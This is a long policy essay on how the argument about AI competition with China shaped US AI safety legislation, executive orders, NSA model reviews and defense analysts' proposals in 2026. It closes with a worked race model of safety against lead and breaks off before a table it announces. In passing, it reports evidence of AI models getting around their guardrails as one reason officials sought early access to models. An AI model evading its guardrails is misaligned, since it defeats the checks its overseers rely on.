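Measures aimed at China have advanced much further in Congress than measures that would bind American developers. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July lawmakers were moving three of the China measures into the defense bill for the coming year, and that Beijing objected. The three are Banks's AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips.

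Opponents used competitiveness as an argument against these controls. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged his old colleagues to leave them out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. He wrote that a bill without them would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Scissors and Wong (2026) took the other side in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, arguing that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

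In early December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed before the final votes, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. On December 9, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the text of the defense bill tightened the limits on chip exports.

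Scott's endorsement is close to a change of position. He had said in June that America could not afford to let China gain an edge, but concern about China was probably not the only pressure on him. A scandal over Nvidia was in the news, and Political Wire ran a headline on the day of his endorsement about Senator Tom Cotton seeking an investigation of the company even if it implicated Trump.

The coming vote will also be hard to interpret. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and a member may vote for this one because of military pay and have no view on chips. In 2025 negotiators dropped another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final defense bill. If the new controls become law, the fact that committee chairs and party leaders agreed to include them will be better evidence of persuasion than the vote count for the whole bill.

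### Rules for American developers

The main objection to safety rules came from House Speaker Mike Johnson. On September 13, 2026, he told CNN that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" on AI development because China would overtake the United States, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later, he said AI companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

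Johnson's argument has two weaknesses. First, most of the bills before Congress would require companies to publish safety plans or let the government test their models, not impose a moratorium. Scott Alexander estimates that these requirements would shorten the American lead by days. Second, if slowing down hands the lead to China, it does so whether the government or the companies make the decision. A voluntary slowdown would reduce the lead by less only if some American companies refused to join it, and those might be the least careful ones.

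Some Republicans tried to combine safety with winning the race. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs a group called Humans First, called for guardrails that protect Americans while making sure China doesn't win. Her position is close to the weaker claim that safety and winning are compatible, and she did not claim that guardrails would add to the US lead.

Senators had begun working on a safety bill before Johnson spoke. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating it with Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the majority leader, John Thune. They were debating a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let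 Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

The negotiators soon disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by mid-September there was almost no time left to act before the November elections. At the end of the month, Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed. He told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

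The standstill had more obvious causes than fear of China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to replace state laws. Trump had also called the danger a "hoax", which made it riskier for Republicans to support a bill.

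Several other bills would bind American developers, and some would slow them down much more than others. Roll Call described three of the bills in September. The most far-reaching bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

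| Measure | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | Restrict and track exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | Congressional leaders agreed to put them in the defense bill |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Remove the company's AI from military systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk | Introduced |
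| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" and let the government order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft | Impose a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced |

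Johnson's warning applies well to the Sanders–Casar bill, because a pause that bound only Americans could use up the whole U.S. lead over China. The warning applies much less to the other four bills, though a power to block models or shut them down could cause long delays if officials used it often.

The Obernolte–Trahan bill would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. When the two representatives released a draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety advocate could reasonably prefer no federal law to one that suspends California's rules and replaces them with weaker ones.

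Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also resisted treating AI safety as a matter of national security. She said her bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Her position suggests that the competitiveness argument may win over Republicans who worry about China but make a bill less attractive to Democrats who distrust secret programs.

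States continued to make rules while Congress argued. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws establishing outside checks on AI. One requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. Both take years to come fully into effect. If other states follow with different rules, developers may accept stricter terms in exchange for a single federal standard.

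### The November elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get hearings, and run investigations.

AI was an issue in the 2026 midterms, but much of the anger was about data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape several important races, and that well-funded groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. (A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.) Public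 First, which supports candidates who favor AI safety, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

That interpretation is convenient for Public First. Republicans did badly across the country and even lost a Senate race in Kansas, where Democrats had not won one since 1932. Many of the candidates the industry backed would probably have lost anyway. Still, legislators may have kept quiet for fear that the industry could punish anyone who voted to regulate it, and the results weaken that threat.

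House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are founding an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The caucus aims to address severe AI risks while keeping the United States competitive. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and argues that AI must be safe and controllable to deliver its full benefits.

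Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, goes further. She supports a pause in advanced AI, a ban on chip sales, and a joint House and Senate committee modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, his priority for the next Congress. Critics would object that each of these proposals helps China, though Slotkin's chip ban partly answers that objection because it would slow China too.

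Amodei combines chip controls with pacing, which would slow American companies. Newsweek quotes his hope that chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation will "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". Congress is close to adopting some of the measures that would slow China but has adopted none that would slow American companies, and members who want only to beat China have no reason to support those.

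The election did not give safety advocates enough votes to pass whatever they like. Republicans had a 53–47 majority in the old Senate. If Democrats kept all their own seats, seven gains would give them 54. They would then need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need 13 Republicans to reach 67 votes, as well as two-thirds of the House. The president would probably veto anything strict, because the administration wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

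### What the public wants

Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans surveyed thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Agreement that high doesn't show how much people would give up for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question didn't mention that China might take the lead, and some people who accept slower progress might object to losing to China.

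Neither result can show whether an appeal to competition with China increases support for safety. To find out, a pollster would have to divide people at random into groups and ask them about the same policy, varying only the reason given for it. One group might read that testing keeps American AI ahead of China's, another that it prevents disasters, and a third no reason. The effect of each message would be the difference in support between the group that read it and the group given no reason.

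The choice of policy limits how large an effect such an experiment can find. If 91% of people already want guardrails, no message can raise support by more than nine points. Support for a waiting period for new models might start nearer to 50%, leaving more room for it to rise. At that level, with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4.4 points. The experiment could detect a large effect but would probably miss one of two or three points.

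A message can also matter without changing anyone's opinion. Members of Congress already know that voters like safety rules, but voters have rarely based their vote on AI safety. A warning about China might make safety rules seem more urgent to a voter who already supports them, or it might remind that voter of a reason to let companies move faster. A pollster who asks only whether people support a policy wouldn't detect either effect.

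### Incidents, voters and the China argument

Incidents and warnings from inside the industry explain Congress's burst of activity in September better than the competitiveness argument does. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks said the bill was largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. The same week, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, renewed his call for a kill switch.

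In response to the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and asked 16 questions about it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill.

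Safety advocates also seem to have thought that incidents would be more persuasive. In September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the summer's incidents, whistleblowers and broken public trust. It refers to national security once and never mentions China.

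Industry lobbying probably helped too. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9 to ask for foundational safety legislation, and said publicly that it wanted mandatory national requirements. Opponents have a harder time arguing that rules would cripple American companies when one of the largest is asking for them. But a company that helps write its own rules may hope to make them weak. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, made that complaint about technology executives in general.

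Legislators who changed position are much harder to find. Thune's support was not new, because he and Klobuchar had already moved a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz is a better candidate. In 2025 he tried to stop states from regulating AI, and a year later he was negotiating over a federal power to block models. But the draft would also have overridden state laws, which he had wanted all along, so he may have been offering safety rules in exchange for that.

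Johnson's position also shifted slightly. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reported that he called for a solution while resisting legislation. He proposed that AI executives meet with political leaders to find the right balance. He also expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI and thought the two countries needed to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected an international agency. He was responding to alarm from AI companies, but China was still his main reason not to legislate.

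The argument may have had the less visible effect of keeping potential supporters from backing out. A Republican worried by Coxon's warning still has to answer the charge of helping China, and can do so by saying that testing would cause a delay of only days. Moran's work on the kill-switch bill and the new caucus would fit that explanation, but concern about the risks alone could also account for it. If the argument does have this effect, it should show up among the six to 13 Republican senators whose votes a safety bill would need in the next Congress, since Democrats who ran against the AI industry have other reasons to vote for it.

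## How the executive branch and defense analysts have received the argument

A president can act on much of the competitiveness argument without Congress. The Commerce Department tests models and licenses chip exports, intelligence agencies can help companies secure their systems, and the White House decides what federal agencies may buy. President Trump's officials have spoken dismissively of AI safety since early 2025, but they have kept much of the work under other names.

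### From Biden's orders to Vance's Paris speech

The Biden administration put AI safety and American leadership in the same policies. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and his national security memorandum a year later had both aims in its title. Pairing the aims doesn't show how far his officials believed one served the other, since a government can pursue two aims that conflict.

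Trump revoked the 2023 order when he took office. A few days later he told officials to end all the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI, as Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He expected it to be won with power plants and chip factories. Compute probably matters more to the American lead than any testing rule, but a country can build power plants and test models at the same time.

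Vance's speech was less hostile to safety than that line suggests. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece, Hodges (2025) notes Vance's concession that not all safety concerns "go out the window". The American Bazaar reported that he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He therefore accepted one of the four ways safety might help the United States win, although he rejected the word "safety", which its supporters use.

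### Safety work under other names

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations." But his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the institute's central task of testing models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers.

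Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave hacking, biology and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention loss of human control. He also told CAISI to assess the AI of America's adversaries and to oppose burdensome regulation by foreign governments, two jobs that had more to do with competition.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie described the new center as keeping the old one's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. Both descriptions fit, because testing continued but officials now had less reason to look for dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated.

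The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance and predicting that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win it (reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Yet it has sections on evaluating models, explaining their behavior and keeping them under control, and it directs officials to watch for unforeseen risks. Steptoe's lawyers expected most of this to take the form of guidance and voluntary tests.

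The plan was stricter about synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises. Steptoe pointed out that many suppliers are abroad and that the rule might not cover a laboratory's privately funded work. The burden would fall on biologists, so the requirement could reduce a catastrophic risk from AI without slowing any AI developer.

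The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, also describes safety goals in different terms. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what safety researchers call alignment, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on both, though he left the funding to Congress. He also told security agencies to help willing companies resist theft and distillation, partly by sharing intelligence and helping to vet staff.

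| Kind of work | What the Trump administration did | Its new name |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Kept it, with voluntary participation | Evaluation |
| Research on understanding and controlling models | Kept it | Interpretability, steerability, controllability |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Planned to enforce it at federally funded institutions | Biosecurity |
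| Preparing for AI accidents | Planned a federal response capacity | Incident response |
| Guarding models and research from theft | Offered companies more help | Security |
| Compulsory reports on safety tests | Dropped them | None |
| Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, on exports of chips and model weights | Moved to revoke it | None |

Officials mostly kept the work that helps the government or places little burden on developers, and dropped duties that bound developers. Trump also signed an order in December 2025 giving the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution (Federal Register, 2025). California's SB 53 was an obvious candidate because it is largely a disclosure law, although a court might well find its requirements constitutional.

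### The June 2026 executive order

By the following spring, the administration wanted to see the most capable models before the public did. Klare attributes the change to evidence of models getting around their guardrails, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. Nothing in his account suggests that officials had come to believe safety rules would increase the American lead.

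Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed Trump's signing of an AI executive order in late May, after it had invited leading AI executives. The draft asked for access to advanced models 90 days before publication, and companies complained of overregulation. The order Trump signed on June 2 asked for access 30 days before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

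The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
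3. A developer can volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to demand a license for Anthropic's newest models.

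Thirty days is about a sixth of a six-month lead, and the 90 days in the draft would have been about half. But a developer could keep using the model for its own research while officials examined it, so the wait would delay sales much more than progress toward the next model. If the developer were still running its own tests, the wait would cause no delay at all. In November Amodei proposed stopping internal use of the model for 60 to 90 days, a far more demanding request than the one the industry had complained about in May.

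The order covers only part of what worries safety advocates. A model that could help someone design a germ but was poor at hacking would not qualify for the process. The process also does not deal with accidents during a company's own tests, like the one at OpenAI in July.

Having the NSA set the threshold also weakens one part of the competitiveness argument. The NSA has expertise few other agencies can match, but its tests are classified. A foreign bank can't use a secret result to decide whether an American model is safer than a Chinese one. CAISI's published evaluations are more useful to such a buyer.

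### Officials' responses to pacing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected slowing down before Amodei proposed it. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He was warning about losing the lead altogether, whereas Amodei's waiting period would shorten it, perhaps by a third to a half. The warning therefore applies to Amodei's proposal only if the remaining lead would be too small to matter or if the delays kept growing.

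Trump responded to Amodei's September essay the day after it was published, blaming the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. He also said that winning would help deal with the risks, which is the reverse of the competitiveness argument.

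Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies considered the industry's concerns overblown or self-serving. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because licensing can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But the waiting period would hurt the developers whose models are improving fastest the most, including Anthropic. Even if Amodei's motives were selfish, the plan would have the same effect on the American lead.

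The administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that in late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord under which the industry would effectively police itself. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had accused Anthropic of being an unreliable supplier.

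Officials were more willing to discuss safety with Beijing than to require it of American companies. Bessent led talks with China on AI safety and national security, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). On September 20, a week after Trump dismissed the call for pacing, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion, and Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

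Bessent's public position softened somewhat. In early October he criticized AI "alarmism" but agreed that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). In November he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An alert system or an understanding about military AI would barely delay American developers, which helps explain why an administration opposed to a slowdown could support it.

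### The NSA and research on codebreaking

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, apparently for the sake of national security. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further research was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency.

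VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and use it to break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

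The two companies said on December 5 that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. The White House promoted their statement. Clayton added that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security".

On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration more broadly, so it may have come from another office. The reports rely on unnamed people, and nobody has published the request.

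If the reports are right, officials accepted in private that a delay can protect the American lead. Whether it would do so here depends on how long it lasts, the same tradeoff as for guarding model weights. Suppose, for illustration, that American researchers would find a serious weakness in encryption six months before Chinese ones, and that pausing to move the work to a better-guarded team would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. A pause of up to about 40 days would then give defenders more expected time to replace the vulnerable encryption, and a longer one would give them less.

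VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, American developers already face some of the delay that critics expect from safety laws, but have no published standards they could follow to avoid it.

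### How analysts disagree

Defense analysts disagree more about what Washington should do about AI's dangers than about whether AI is dangerous. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, tried to combine speed with caution in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), which describes two races. One is the contest with China for economic and military power, which he wants America to dominate. The other is humanity's race to keep control of superintelligence, which he thinks no country can win by developing it first.

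Beall groups his proposals under three headings:

- Protect. Tighten export controls, stop Chinese researchers from renting restricted chips, and fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- Promote. Remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, build power plants, and sell American AI to allies.
- Prepare. Give the government classified tests for weapons use and loss of control, seek a treaty with China, and keep nationalization as a last resort.

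Better security helps in both races, and so does alignment research that makes military systems dependable. But the same companies and models are in both races. Beall wants "deregulation and acceleration" in the race with China, while saying that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. If faster development brings uncontrollable AI closer, a policy that helps against China makes the other race harder. He proposes a treaty to resolve this conflict, so his plan depends heavily on Beijing's willingness to sign one.

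Egan, Michaels and Withers, researchers at CNAS, see risk management as a prerequisite for progress. Their approach depends less on Beijing because it concentrates on what the US government can do at home. Their position is the closest of these to the competitiveness argument, because they expect the measures themselves to keep American AI advancing.

After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, Rasser proposed that Congress create an agency with legal authority to review the security of frontier models and order emergency remedies. The agency would treat every developer alike. He hopes allied governments would recognize its findings, which could let a company test a model once and sell it in several countries.

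Rasser expects critics to object that industry would capture such an agency. He replies that companies already have too much influence without one, since Amazon's unverified claims about a rival's model led the government to act within a day. This answers Sacks's complaint about capture well, but it doesn't prove that an agency would be faster or fairer. The NSA's reported reviews strengthen Rasser's case, because a public agency would at least have to explain why it held a model back.

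Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute thinks Washington can hurt itself by talking too much to other countries about catastrophic risk from AI. In *Promethean Rivalry*, a CNAS report, he calls the American focus on that risk in diplomacy with China "counterproductive". Many developing countries want AI for growth and suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from using it fully. China encourages that suspicion and offers them a more hopeful vision. If these countries then adopt Chinese AI, they get it from an industry whose safety culture Drexel considers the greatest source of catastrophic risk.

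Drexel objects more to the message about AI safety than to the safety work itself. He recommends continuing diplomacy on AI safety, but more discreetly, and thinks spreading American AI may reduce the danger more than a limited agreement with Beijing would. An American company could follow his advice by testing its models carefully and advertising what they can do for a hospital or a farm. Advocates who win support at home by warning of extinction can't easily follow it, because foreign governments hear those warnings too.

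Drexel's case depends on Chinese developers remaining less careful than American ones. The safety measures that Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot introduced in the autumn make that less certain, though most are too new to show a lasting change. Drexel also doubts that China will cooperate substantially, while Beall thinks the two countries have to cooperate. China's answer to Bessent's proposed alert system would be a small test of which of them is right.

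### What security professionals think

We can't tell what defense and intelligence professionals in general believe from a handful of published analysts, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write reports and give talks, and serving officials often can't speak freely. Beall says that many of the people he talks to in Congress, industry and two administrations think nobody can stop the race. But his contacts may not be typical, and their belief that the race can't be stopped doesn't show whether they think safety would help America win it.

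An anonymous survey of people who build, buy, guard or use AI for the government would provide good evidence, if the sample didn't depend on who volunteered. It would need separate questions about each part of the argument, because the same intelligence officer may strongly favor guarding model weights, doubt that public testing wins foreign customers, and oppose any waiting period. Almost everyone supports safety when it requires no tradeoff, so it would also help to ask each person which measure they would give up first if it delayed American models by a month.

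## Whether a larger lead would make developers more careful

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a more developed version of Trump's remark that winning would help deal with AI's risks. It describes two ways the competition could stand in two years. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

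Anthropic thinks a close race would be more dangerous because companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. A long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. For example, if American developers made an advance in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview was in 2026, China would not have similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the American lead is large.

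The idea is older than Anthropic's paper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead if it needed more time to make superintelligence safe. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that supporting chip controls did not conflict with worrying about a race, because he was worried about a race between equals.

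### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A developer with a larger lead could use the extra time to get further ahead. In Anthropic's better scenario, the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing". If American developers were using much of that lead for safety, it would probably be shrinking. The paper's recommendations, which also include exporting more American AI, might lengthen the lead. But none of them would make developers use it for safety, as the rules in Amodei's pacing proposals would.

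Anthropic supports its claim about neck-and-neck races with reasoning about incentives and gives no example of a long lead making a company careful. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence in such matters to religious faith.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise the same doubt about governments. They object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would regard safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. That is slightly harsh, since Trump told agencies in a June memorandum to prioritize research on steering and controlling AI. But a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it to wait, and Trump has refused to make developers do so.

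American companies held back several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of the claim that a larger lead would make developers more careful. Goldstein recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April. The American lead was then about eight months, so this case fits the claim. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack fits badly, because it came soon after Kimi K3 had made the lead look much smaller.

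Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped general releases of new advanced models and postponed its next training run. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Estimates of the American lead had risen by then, but so had Amodei's fear of what the next models could do. These few cases suggest that alarm about a particular model slows companies down more reliably than a comfortable lead does.

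Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is at least mild evidence against the view that markets force every company to go as fast as it can.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic will have much of a lead to use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to "burn its lead" on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic's rivals include other American companies, so a two-year American lead over China would not put Anthropic any further ahead of OpenAI.

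### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, created a simple mathematical model of this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff depends on the outcome and on its enmity, e, which is how much the team minds a rival's success.

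| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI succeeds | 1 |
| A rival's AI succeeds | 1 − e |
| Disaster, whoever causes it | 0 |

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1, and B could win with any safety level below 0.5. B would expect a payoff of almost 0.5 if it won with a safety level just below 0.5, but only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it let A win. B would therefore take fewer precautions and win.

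To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety to 0.6. Its score is then 0.3, so B could win only with a safety level below 0.3. B now expects about 0.3 whether it wins or lets A win, and has no reason to undercut A. A wins the race with a 40% chance of causing a disaster. In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability,

winner's safety = gap in capability / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If A's advantage over B doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, A could afford to be completely safe. If enmity instead rose from 0.5 to 1, A's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%.

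The model supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead permits more safety, but enmity matters just as much. A policy that made the lead 50% longer and enmity 50% stronger would leave the winner no more careful than before.

### How long a lead is long enough

The formula also applies to leads measured in months. Giving up all precautions raises a team's score by 1, so a gap of 0.3 means the leader is ahead by 30% of the time full precautions would take. The table shows the leader's chance of avoiding disaster at an enmity of 1.

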